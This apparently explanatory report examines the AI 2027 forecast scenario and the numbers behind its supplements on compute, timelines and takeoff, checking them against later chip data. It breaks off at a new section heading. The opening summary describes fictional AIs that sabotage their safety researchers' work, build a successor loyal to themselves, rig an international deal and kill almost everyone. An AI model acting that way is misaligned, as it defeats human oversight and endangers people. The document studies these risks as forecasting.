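# AI 2027 and the forecasts behind its dates

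## The scenario and its three quantitative forecasts

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario of how artificial intelligence might develop from mid-2025 to the end of the decade. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published it online on 3 April 2025. In the story, AI systems take over the coding at a leading American AI company in March 2027 and the rest of its research a few months later. By December 2027 the company has a system far better than any human at every cognitive task. Three of the research supplements published with the scenario contain numerical forecasts of computing power, the date when AI automates coding, and the speed of progress after that.

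Kokotajlo is a former researcher at OpenAI. In August 2021 he wrote a shorter scenario that stopped at 2026. AI 2027 credits it with several correct predictions, including export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million, but acknowledges that it got many things wrong. He founded the AI Futures Project to produce the sequel, as Alexander, a well-known blogger, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a forecasting competition. Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and Dean was a Harvard student interested in AI hardware. Lifland described who did what in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He wrote a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, and Larsen joined around the middle of that year. Dean worked part-time and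 made the forecasts of computing power and security, while Lifland focused on the other two quantitative forecasts towards the end. Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. The team also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis in assigned roles, and collected comments from more than 100 readers.

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional company invented to avoid singling out a real one. In late 2025 its newest public model is Agent-0, and the company has just finished training Agent-1, which is unusually good at helping with AI research. By early 2026 OpenBrain is improving its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI. China begins to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026, and late that year a cheap version of Agent-1 comes out while the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil. Agent-2 appears in January 2027, and in February Chinese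 spies steal its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. In March OpenBrain has Agent-3, the first superhuman coder, and runs 200,000 copies of it. In July the company releases a smaller version to the public and announces that it has achieved artificial general intelligence. Agent-4 follows in September and is better at AI research than any human, but the company's safety researchers find circumstantial evidence that it is sabotaging their work. In October a whistleblower leaks their memo to the New York Times. A joint committee of government and company people must then decide whether to race on or slow down, with the leading Chinese company two months behind. In the race ending, Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027, and robots build more robots through 2028. The United States and China sign a deal in 2028 that their misaligned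 AIs have rigged, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a bioweapon. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain switches to a safer design whose reasoning people can read. The new systems turn out to be aligned with humans, though the company has too little time to verify this. The two countries again reach a deal, this time with only the Chinese AIs misaligned.

### The supplements

AI 2027 presents its forecast as a story, which leaves little room for arguments about chip packaging or growth rates. Those arguments are in five supplements, listed under *Research*. One is about the goals that advanced AIs might end up with, and another is about how spies could steal models and secrets. The other three supply most of the scenario's numbers.

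*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates how much AI computing power the world will have through 2027, how much of it the leading company will use, and what that company can train and run with its share. It projects that the world's AI computing power will grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, and that the two or three largest AI companies will each have 15–20% of it by then.

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when the leading company would have a superhuman coder running internally, whether or not the public knew about it. Their two models gave median dates between 2027 and 2032, depending on the model and on who supplied the inputs. Every model-based forecast had 2027 among the most likely years.

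*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) assumes a superhuman coder in March 2027 and estimates how long it would then take to reach superintelligence if nobody increased the computing power used for training. The median estimate is about one year, with an 80% interval for the arrival date from June 2027 to some time after 2100.

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander complained that many people had missed the supplements' existence. Speaking for himself and not for the team, he argued that the supplements turn the scenario from a "cool story" into a "research-backed debate contribution". The claim that a company automates its research in 2027 becomes worth arguing over when a reader can trace the date to a model, look at the inputs and say which of them is wrong. Alexander's argument is weaker for any number in the story that has no such model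 behind it or is only loosely connected to one.

### The four milestones

The authors use four milestones to measure progress after coding is automated. All four refer to the leading company's internal systems, which in the scenario can be months ahead of anything on sale.

A superhuman coder (SC) is an AI that does all the coding in AI research as well as the company's best engineer, but faster and in large numbers. Under Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition, the company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers, and each copy would on average finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the best engineer. A company with 1,000 researchers could therefore run 30,000 copies, each doing in one hour what takes its best engineer 30 hours. The definition doesn't cover deciding which experiments to run, so an SC may still depend on people for that.

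A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) does the whole job of the best human AI researcher, with the same requirements for speed and number of copies as an SC. It mainly adds research taste, which is the ability to choose the next experiment and see what its result implies. Suppose a new training method works on small models and fails on large ones. If a scientist said which test to write, an SC would produce the code almost at once, but a SAR would also come up with the test.

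The superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) surpasses the company's best researcher by twice the gap in skill between that researcher and the median one. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure this gap in doublings of the value of a researcher's labour. If, for illustration, the best researcher's work is worth four times the median researcher's, the gap is two doublings. The SIAR is then four doublings above the best researcher, so its work is worth sixteen times as much. The speed and number of copies are the same as before.

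The definition of artificial superintelligence (ASI) extends the same kind of comparison to every cognitive task, and to whole professions instead of one company's staff. An ASI would surpass the world's best trial lawyer by twice the gap between that lawyer and the median trial lawyer, and it would do the same in chemistry, military planning and all other cognitive work.

### Measures of ability, speed and computing power

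To forecast progress up to the SC, Lifland and Jurkovic relied on a measure from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled human needs for the task. The model itself may finish much sooner. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that was current when the scenario came out, had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, meaning it succeeded four times out of five on tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes. Five doublings would bring that horizon to eight hours, a working day.

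The main quantity in forecasting progress after the SC is the AI R&D progress multiplier. A multiplier of 5 means that a company using AI improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in five weeks without AI. The multiplier accounts for time spent waiting for experiments to finish, so writing code a hundred times faster can produce a multiplier far below 100.

The multiplier applies only to algorithms. AI 2027 attributes about half of past AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power, so when the multiplier reaches 10 in June 2027 of the story, it estimates that overall progress is about 5 times as fast. The multiplier is also relative to the speed of human research, and returns still diminish. AI 2027 gives a hypothetical example in which the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, halves every year under human research. A multiplier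 of 100 would make it halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before the improvements ran out.

The size of a training run is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. GPT-4 took about 2×10²⁵. Dean measured the stock of chips in H100-equivalents, which let him add up chips of different makes and generations. One H100-equivalent is the processing performance of one Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2024. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second and its successor, the B200, about 2.5 times as many, so a data centre with 1,000 B200s has about 2,500 H100-equivalents.

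### Median date and modal year

Despite the scenario's title, its authors did not think superhuman AI was more likely than not to arrive by 2027. A forecast of this kind spreads probability over many years. The median date is the point by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the event has happened, and the modal year is the single year with the most probability. When a forecaster thinks something may well come soon but could also take decades, the median falls later than the modal year.

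A forecaster might give a 10% chance that the superhuman coder arrives before 2027, 18% that it arrives in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the other 48% spread thinly over later years or never. The modal (most likely) year is then 2027, but the median falls in 2029, when the cumulative probability rises from 42% to 52%. The forecaster could set a story in 2027 because it is the most likely year and still expect the coder to arrive later.

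In AI 2027's footnotes, the authors describe the scenario as "something like our mode" and put their median dates somewhat later. In November 2025 they added a note to the main page to prevent misunderstandings about this. They have kept revising the dates since, and the most recent revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), shortened their timelines slightly.

### Which number goes with which forecast

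The table lists the scenario's main quantities and the supplement AI 2027 refers readers to for each. The dates for the later milestones come from the race ending.

| Quantity | Value in the scenario | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | Timelines |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | Takeoff |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | Takeoff |
| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 | Takeoff |
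| Training runs | Agent-0: 10²⁷ FLOP; Agent-1: 4×10²⁷; Agent-2: 2×10²⁸; Agent-3 and Agent-4: a further 10²⁸ each | Compute |
| OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power | 20% in August 2027 | Compute |
| AI copies at work on research | 200,000 of Agent-3 at 30 times human speed (March 2027); 300,000 of Agent-4 at about 50 times (September 2027) | Compute |
| Progress multiplier | 1.5 in early 2026; 3 in January 2027; 4 in March; 10 in June; 50 in September | Takeoff |

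A few of the dates are slightly inconsistent. The scenario's milestone table lists the superhuman AI researcher under August, but Agent-4, the model that fills that role, first appears in the September chapter. The table lists superintelligence under December 2027, while the summary of the research behind the scenario puts it in 2028.

Many of the entries have a footnote in the story that cites the relevant supplement. The footnote for the 200,000 copies of Agent-3, for instance, starts from a model of about 10 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and 6% of OpenBrain's computing power, and cites Dean for the rest. The footnote for the multiplier of 4 in the same month cites the takeoff supplement and describes the figure as an "uncertain best guess". These footnotes show where to find the reasoning, but the calculations did not necessarily come before the story. Lifland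 told AXRP that it was truer of the compute forecast than of the other two that the calculations came first.

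## The compute forecast: from chip production to the scenario's training runs

To estimate the sizes of the scenario's training runs, Dean multiplies the number of AI chips in the world by the share that the leading company uses, then divides that company's chips among training, experiments, customers and the AI researchers it runs. The later steps have less evidence behind them. Chip manufacturers publish their expansion plans, but in April 2025 nobody could look up how a company would divide its computing power once AI was doing its research.

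### The world's stock of chips

Dean estimated the world's stock of AI compute at 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 and projected 100 million by the end of 2027. The projected growth of about 2.25x a year is the product of a 1.35x annual improvement in chip performance per unit area and a 1.65x annual increase in the total area of AI chips produced.

The 1.35x figure is a historical trend measured by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power. Dean checked it against Nvidia's plans. He expected Rubin, the chip he thought most companies would be using in 2027, to perform 6×10¹⁵ operations a second, six times as many as an H100. But a Rubin has about 2.4 times as much silicon, so it does 6 ÷ 2.4 = 2.5 times as much work per unit of area. That is roughly 1.35x a year over three years.

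Production depends on three inputs: silicon wafers etched with circuits, packaging that joins processors closely to memory, and high-bandwidth memory. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates the first two, and SK Hynix of South Korea leads in the third. Dean estimated that AI chips took at most 3% of TSMC's most advanced wafer output in 2023, so he expected wafers to be plentiful until 2028. Packaging and memory were the bottlenecks, and suppliers were planning to grow both by about 1.6x a year. Dean expected them to double capacity each year instead, since both had grown 2.5x in 2024. He then divided by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make. The two adjustments nearly cancel, so his estimate of 1.65x a year is close to the suppliers' plans.

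Data from 2025 support his choice of bottlenecks. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory that year, but only about 12% of its advanced logic production.

The forecast puts the stock at 8.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, 18 million in 2025, 40 million in 2026 and 100 million in 2027. The 2027 increase is a little above trend because Dean expected AI systems to help design chips that year. He assumed the average new chip would be 2.4 times as efficient as an H100, rather than the 2.2 times implied by the trend. This raises 2027 production from 55 million to 60 million H100-equivalents and adds about 5% to the final stock.

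### The leading company's share

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so Dean made separate forecasts for owners and users. He based the 2025 forecast for owners on announced budgets. Microsoft, for example, had announced $80 billion of AI spending. He assumed that 70% of it, or $56 billion, would go on servers, enough to buy 2.4 million H100-equivalents at $23,000 each. No such budgets existed for 2027, so he relied on judgement. For instance, he expected Microsoft's share of the world's chips to rise from 13% to 18% because OpenAI needs them, and Meta's to fall from 12% to 9% because its open models bring in less revenue.

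Among users of computing power, Dean used OpenAI as his example of the leading company. He estimated that it had about 460,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, or 5% of the world's stock, and projected a share of 15–20% by the end of 2027. The share grows by about 1.5x a year and the stock by 2.25x, so the company's computing power grows by about 3.4x a year, or 40x over three years, reaching 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents. Dean expected a lead to compound, partly through revenue and partly because a company with better AI researchers pulls further ahead, so this part of the forecast also depends a little on the scenario's story.

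### What the company does with it

The next step divides the leading company's computing power by use. The main rows of Dean's table are these:

| Use | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average computing power (H100-equivalents) | 250,000 | 1 million | 4 million | 7 million | 15 million |
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Generating synthetic training data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
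| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

He could roughly check his figures for 2024. The share of compute he assigned to serving customers implied that OpenAI's models processed about 2 trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of one). That seemed plausible, since Sam Altman had said in February 2024 that they generated 100 billion words a day. The 1% for research automation came to about 16 minutes of model output per employee per day.

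The columns for 2027 are based on the argument that once AIs can write all the code, a company has more research labour than it can use and too few chips to test its ideas. The company therefore moves computing power into experiments and limits the share for running AI researchers to 6%, since more of them would only add to the ideas waiting to be tested. Training gets a smaller share of a growing total, so it stays roughly constant in absolute terms. The takeoff forecast simplifies this by holding training compute fixed.

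### Agent-1, factor by factor

Dean calculated the compute for each training run from the average world stock during the months of training, the company's share of that stock, and the fraction of the share given to training. The fifth column below is the product of these three numbers.

| Model | World stock | Company's share | Given to training | Chips in training (H100-equivalents) | Operations |
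|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 (October 2024 – May 2025) | 10 million | 6% | 40% | 240,000 | 10²⁷ |
| Agent-1 (July 2025 – February 2026) | 18 million | 9% | 40% | 650,000 | 4×10²⁷ |
| Agent-2 (April 2026 – March 2027) | 38 million | 14% | 36% | 1.9 million | 2×10²⁸ |
| Agent-3 (March – August 2027) | 60 million | 16% | 24% | 2.3 million | a further 10²⁸ |
| Agent-4 (August – December 2027) | 80 million | 18% | 20% | 2.9 million | a further 10²⁸ |

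For Agent-1, 9% of 18 million is 1.62 million H100-equivalents, and 40% of that is about 650,000. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, these chips could perform 6.5×10²⁰ operations a second, for a theoretical maximum of 1.3×10²⁸ over seven and a half months (about 20 million seconds). Real training runs fall well short of the maximum because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. At 30% utilization, the rate in Dean's usage table, the total is 3.9×10²⁷, which rounds to his figure. At the 40% he assumes elsewhere in the supplement, it would be about 5×10²⁷.

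The same calculation at 30% gives figures close to those for all the other runs. Agent-3 and Agent-4 have a plus sign in Dean's table because the company trains no new large model from scratch in 2027. It continues to train the one it built in 2026, mostly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that worked.

### Hundreds of thousands of copies

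In early 2027 the company has an average of 7 million H100-equivalents, and 6% of them is about 400,000. To convert this into a number of AI researchers, Dean had to consider memory. Before a model produces each token, the chips must read all its parameters and a record of the text that each copy is working on. How fast they can read usually matters more than how fast they can calculate.

He assumed that by 2027 the company would have its own chip for this work, equal to 100 H100s in processing and 200 in memory bandwidth. The 400,000 H100-equivalents would then be 4,000 of these chips. The model has 10 trillion parameters, an estimate scaled up from the rumoured size of GPT-4o. At half a byte per parameter, it takes up 5 terabytes. A copy working with 20,000 tokens of text needs about another 25 gigabytes.

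Many copies can share one reading of the parameters, but the chips must also read a separate record for each copy, so running more copies makes each one slower. Dean estimated that the company could use 1,000 chips to run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second or 1,000 copies at 1,350. For early 2027, he chose a speed between these two, with the full 4,000 chips running 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second.

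These numbers could come from loading the model 1,000 times, with each instance spread over four chips and serving 300 copies. For every token, the four chips read 5 terabytes of parameters and 7.5 terabytes of records. They can read 2,880 terabytes a second, so each copy runs at about 230 tokens a second (2,880 ÷ 12.5). With 200 copies per instance, which gives the story's total of 200,000 copies of Agent-3, the records shrink to 5 terabytes and the speed rises to 288 tokens a second. Dean treats human thinking as roughly ten words a second, so this is nearly 30 times human speed if a token counts as a word. The story and the supplement give different numbers of copies, but the same chips could run either.

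By late 2027 the forecast has 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second. The number of chips has grown 2.5x since the beginning of the year, while copies multiplied by speed has grown 3.7x. The difference comes from the model, which Dean expected to shrink from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion even as it became far more capable. (The supplement's summary has about a million copies at 50 times human speed for the same period, which doesn't match the detailed table.)

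### Which parts depend on the story

In his summary, Dean described the sections on chip production and distribution as "relatively informed and independent of the AI 2027 scenario", and the other three, on usage, AI researchers and industry totals, as "far more conditional" on the scenario's AI progress. He rated these three more favorably in the labels at the head of each section, where he called only the usage section a best guess and gave the other two the same label as the chip forecast, "uncertain but informed".

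The summary is the better guide to the number of AI copies. Working out speed from memory bandwidth is ordinary engineering that anyone can check, but the calculation starts from a chip that AI helps to design, a 6% share taken from the best-guess section, and a model that shrinks because AI researchers keep improving it. The table of copies also assumes the scenario's milestones, from a superhuman coder in the first quarter of 2027 to superintelligence in the fourth. It therefore estimates how large OpenBrain's AI workforce would be if those milestones were reached on time, and is not evidence that they would be.

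The sizes of the training runs depend only partly on AI automating research. Until the end of 2026, the company keeps giving 40% of its computing power to training, as Dean thought OpenAI did in 2024. Agent-1 and most of Agent-2 would therefore be about as large if AI never automated any research. The sizes of Agent-3 and Agent-4 depend on the company moving chips into experiments, which makes sense only if it already has AIs that can keep those chips in use. The compute forecast makes a training run of 2×10²⁸ operations plausible by March 2027, but a separate argument is needed to show that a run of that size is enough to produce a superhuman coder.

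The same dependence came up when Dean, who posts on the forum LessWrong as romeo, answered a reader's detailed objections about Nvidia's chips. The reader argued that Rubin would deliver about twice the performance of its predecessor, Blackwell, and that companies would probably not train on it before 2027. That would limit models in late 2026 to about 10²⁸ operations. Dean agreed with all of this. His own estimates were about 2.0x for Rubin, after adjusting for chip size, and 10²⁸ operations for an early version of Agent-2 in late 2026.

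The reader's other objection was a bigger problem for the forecast. A much larger version, Rubin Ultra, was due about a year after Rubin, so companies had a reason to build more slowly and wait for it instead of rushing to fill huge data centres with the first version. Dean agreed again, and said he had written the forecast before he knew Nvidia's plans for Rubin Ultra. He added that by this point the forecast "starts to be affected somewhat by the intelligence explosion", which creates urgent demand for chips to run experiments and automated researchers. This is a fair answer within the scenario, but if AI progress is slower, companies lose that reason to rush and the objection stands.

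Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026), part of a separate scenario, borrows its projection of the world's stock of compute from Dean's forecast. It says his forecast does not presuppose the AI 2027 team's predictions about AI progress, which is nearly true of the part it borrows.

### The forecast and the chips since

Epoch AI has since published estimates of most of the same quantities. The world figures below come from its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and the OpenAI totals come from its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

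| Quantity | Forecast of April 2025 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | about 20 million sold; 12–16 million in operation |
| Growth of world stock during 2025 | 2.1x | about 3x |
| OpenAI, end of 2024 | 460,000 | 386,000 |
| Leading company, around the end of 2025 | 1.6 million | 1.74 million (OpenAI) |
| Its share of the world's computing power | 9% | 10–15% |

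The two sets of numbers measure slightly different things. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts all chips delivered by five large designers, including those not yet installed, without subtracting old ones. Dean assumed that chips last about four years and included some 2 million H100-equivalents from before 2023. Epoch also compares chips by their speed at 8-bit arithmetic, while Dean used a measure that adjusts for the number of bits. Epoch considers this choice unimportant in most cases. The delay between delivery and use matters more. If installation takes three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, and if it takes six, about 12 million. Dean's estimate of 18 million falls between the number sold and the number running.

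The forecast is good, though partly through luck. The stock tripled to 20 million, so it must have started 2025 at under 7 million, below Dean's figure of 8.5 million. He started too high and then expected too little growth, and the two errors largely offset each other.

The estimate for OpenAI is better supported than most, because the company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this capacity into chips using the mix of models Nvidia was selling and the power each draws, which gives a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents. A second method, based on OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, gives 1.64 million. Both figures probably exclude the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which could raise the total by as much as a quarter.

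Before any of this was known, Dean had discussed a Bloomberg report that seemed to show OpenAI getting only 16,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units, equivalent to about 80,000 H100s. He guessed that the report was misleading or incomplete. He wrote that he would be very surprised if OpenAI had less than the equivalent of a million H100s by the end of 2025, and it turned out to have considerably more.

The evidence is much weaker for China, which has about 12% of the world's AI computing power in the scenario. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* arrives at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents by two separate methods, including smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad. That would be 14% of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025, but ChinaTalk is confident of its number only to within a factor of ten.

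### 2026, and the path to 100 million

Computing capacity has grown faster in 2026 than Dean forecast. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, and total capacity grew 2.6x in the year to mid-2026. Dean forecast that the stock would grow 2.2x during 2026, from 18 to 40 million. If the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 also grew 2.6x in a year, the total would be about 52 million at the end of 2026. Spending is also higher than forecast. Dean expected $600 billion of spending on AI data centres in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, whereas Epoch AI expected investment in AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026.

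*The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, an August 2026 newspaper article by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, projects that the number of chips will double roughly every nine months, from about 20 million "today" to 200 million by the end of 2028. That implies about 80 million at the end of 2027, fewer than Dean's 100 million. But Epoch gave the 20 million figure for the end of 2025, so the projection probably starts from an outdated count. Dean's figure for 2027 looks about right, or somewhat low.

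OpenAI's plans also fit Dean's forecast that the leading company would be using around 10 gigawatts by December 2027. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts that year. If this means 12 gigawatts, and chips keep improving in energy efficiency as they did in 2024 and 2025, OpenAI would have about 19 million H100-equivalents, near the top of Dean's range, though it still has to build the data centres. Epoch also points out that a company can't outgrow the industry indefinitely. If the two largest AI companies start with a combined 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple it every year while the world's total triples, they reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five. After that they can grow only as fast as chip production. This limit should take effect after 2027, as should the limit on wafers that Dean expected to slow growth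 in chip production to about 1.25x a year.

Dean's electricity forecast was poor, though this hardly matters for the scenario. He expected the world's AI data centres to need 15 gigawatts in 2025. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*, reporting on Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, gives 29.6 gigawatts for a stock of 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Dean calculated power from the number of chips, so the error didn't affect the scenario's training runs.

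The capacity to run AI copies has grown faster than raw computing power. Epoch has a theoretical index of how many requests a chip can serve at once when AI agents work through long tasks. By this measure, the world's capacity grew 4.6x in the year to mid-2026, the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Most of the gain came from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which have more and faster memory. Dean expected a special in-house chip to provide this kind of advantage in 2027, and chips that anyone can buy already provide some of it. But when Epoch tested one Blackwell system on a real model, throughput was about half what the index predicted. Epoch also expects growth to slow because the next generation of chips is a smaller improvement.

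### Training runs are harder to check

The forecast looks weakest on how companies divide their computing power. Dean's forecast has the leading company using 30% of its computing power to serve customers in 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between customers and research. Epoch had earlier found that OpenAI used most of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other research, and only a minority for the final training runs of its models. Dean gave experiments 4% that year and training runs 40%. Some of the disagreement may be about labels, since a large trial run could count as either an experiment or a training run.

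The share of chips used for training makes a real difference to Agent-1. If research gets half of a company's chips and final training runs get less than half of that, as in 2024, training receives under 25% of the total instead of 40%. With the same chip stock and the same company's share of it, Agent-1 would then be trained with fewer than 2.5×10²⁷ operations.

The largest known training run listed by Epoch AI is that of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. That is half the training compute of Agent-0, which the scenario's company finished in May 2025, and an eighth of Agent-1's. Leading companies now publish little about their training runs, so a larger one may well have gone unannounced. OpenAI had enough chips by the end of 2025 to train a model with as much compute as Agent-1, but no public evidence shows that it or anyone else used 650,000 H100-equivalents for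 seven months to train a single model.

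## The timelines forecast: when a superhuman coder arrives

Dean's compute forecast gives the size of OpenBrain's training runs, but neither it nor Lifland and Jurkovic's timelines forecast calculates how large a run would have to be to produce a superhuman coder (SC). Lifland and Jurkovic looked at how fast AI systems were improving at coding, estimated how much more they had to improve to become an SC, and worked out when they would reach that level.

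The timelines forecast uses two methods to estimate when a superhuman coder will arrive. The time-horizon method extends the trend METR found in the length of task an AI can complete. The benchmarks-and-gaps method estimates when AI will match the best humans on a set of AI research problems, then adds time for each difficulty of real work that those problems leave out. Lifland put more weight on the second method because it deals with those difficulties one at a time.

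Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who worked at METR, each chose their own inputs for both methods. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied inputs only for the benchmarks-and-gaps method. All of them assumed no war, pandemic, supply disruption or deliberate slowdown would interfere.

For most inputs, the forecasters gave a range they were 80% sure of. A program picks a value from each range, calculates when the SC arrives, and repeats this many times. The ranges are lopsided because a quantity that might be a third as large as expected might also be three times as large, which leaves much more room for delay than for an early arrival. This is partly why several of the forecasts stretch past 2050.

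### Extending METR's trend

In ordinary work, the length of a task doesn't limit human programmers the way it limits AI. A good programmer can write long programs as well as short ones, and people usually do better on a hard problem if they have more time, but AI systems stop improving when a task is too long for them. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* attributes this to how AI companies train their models. Most training consists of short tasks, such as predicting the next word, because a computer can easily grade billions of them. Companies can't have an AI practise a long task, such as founding a business, that many times.

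These are the inputs to the time-horizon method, with 80% ranges in brackets:

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon at the start | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 80% time horizon required for an SC | 10 work-years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 work-months (16 hours to 2 work-years) |
| Doubling time in March 2025 | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Chance that growth is exponential | 45% | 50% |
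| Chance that growth is superexponential | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that growth is subexponential | 10% | 10% |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | 4 months (0.5 to 30) |
| Lead of unreleased models over public ones | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) |

The 4.5-month doubling time is a compromise. METR had found that time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but every 3.5 months from 2024 onward. On SWE-bench Verified, a separate coding benchmark, the doubling time was 2.5 months. Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged that the 2019–2025 trend was the most robust and that the trend since 2024 had few data points, but they chose a number much closer to the recent trend.

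Their biggest disagreement was about how long a horizon an SC needs. Lifland thought an AI able to do real projects that take people six months could probably automate large coding projects. He raised this to 10 years on METR's scale because he expected METR's tasks, which have clear goals and quick feedback, to be easier for AI than real work. The people METR timed also weren't the world's best engineers and didn't know the code. On problems from METR's own code, such outsiders took 5 to 18 times longer than people who knew it. The upper limit of 1,200 years reflects Lifland's doubts about METR's scale. He did not think AI research contains projects that long.

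Jurkovic argued for a much lower number. By METR's own measure, the human testers had a time horizon of only about 90 minutes, so an AI might outperform people at many coding tasks well before it reached a horizon of months. But the AI Futures Project thinks the humans scored so low mainly because they gave up on long test tasks that they had little reason to finish. If so, their score is a poor guide to what programmers can do at work and to what an SC needs.

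The last two rows adjust for speed, cost and unreleased models. The AIs METR tested were already about 5 times faster than humans and 5 to 10 times cheaper on average, so Lifland and Jurkovic added only four months to reach the speed and cost that an SC requires. They then subtracted about a month, because METR tests public models and companies may have better ones they haven't released.

### When each doubling takes less time

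Under exponential growth, the time horizon doubles every 4.5 months. Going from 15 minutes to 240 hours (1.5 work-months) takes 9.9 doublings, or about 45 months.

In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third 3.65, so the AI reaches a two-hour horizon after 12.2 months instead of 13.5. The difference is small at first, but the tenth doubling takes only 1.7 months.

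Lifland and Jurkovic described this rule in words. The corresponding formula, which titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) sets out from their code, is the sum of a geometric series. (titotal is the pen name of a computational physicist.) If T₀ is the time for the first doubling and n is the number of doublings, the total time is:

T = T₀ × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

For Jurkovic's threshold, n is 9.9 doublings and 0.9ⁿ is about 0.35, so the total is 4.5 × 0.65 ÷ 0.1, or about 29 months. Lifland's threshold of 10 work-years, or 20,000 hours, takes 16.3 doublings, so 0.9ⁿ is 0.18 and the total is 37 months.

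The subexponential case works the other way, with each doubling taking 10% more time. The results for all three are as follows, before any of the other adjustments:

| Required horizon | Doublings | Exponential | Superexponential | Subexponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 work-months (Jurkovic) | 9.9 | 45 months | 29 months | 71 months |
| 10 work-years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months | 168 months |

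Lifland's threshold is more than 80 times as high as Jurkovic's. This delays the SC by over two years if growth is exponential, but by only eight months if it is superexponential, because the later doublings are so short that their number hardly matters. The formula can never give more than T₀ ÷ 0.1, or 45 months, however long the required horizon, so with these inputs even an infinite horizon arrives around the end of 2028.

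The forecast therefore depends heavily on how likely superexponential growth is. Lifland and Jurkovic had two main reasons for taking it seriously. One was the recent speed-up in METR's data. The other was that a person who can manage a one-month project probably needs to learn little more to manage a two-month one, whereas going from one day to two may be a bigger step. The AI Futures Project similarly argued that once an AI can plan, organise and learn new skills, it can break a project of almost any length into smaller pieces.

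They were less sure that this applied to AI, which had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning. They gave a 10% probability to subexponential growth because progress could slow if each longer horizon required a lot of training on tasks of that length.

Lifland told AXRP in 2026 that he had thought growth should be superexponential, but he gave it the same weight as exponential growth because he didn't see much empirical support for it and other people disagreed. He set the 10% reduction even more crudely, choosing a figure that "seems roughly reasonable" and giving it no range. Critics later objected to both the shape of the curve and the evidence for it.

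The doubling time also matters a great deal. With METR's long-run figure of seven months, exponential growth would take 69 months to reach Jurkovic's threshold and 114 months to reach Lifland's. Without the other adjustments, the superhuman coder would then arrive in about 2031 or 2034.

### From a benchmark to a real company

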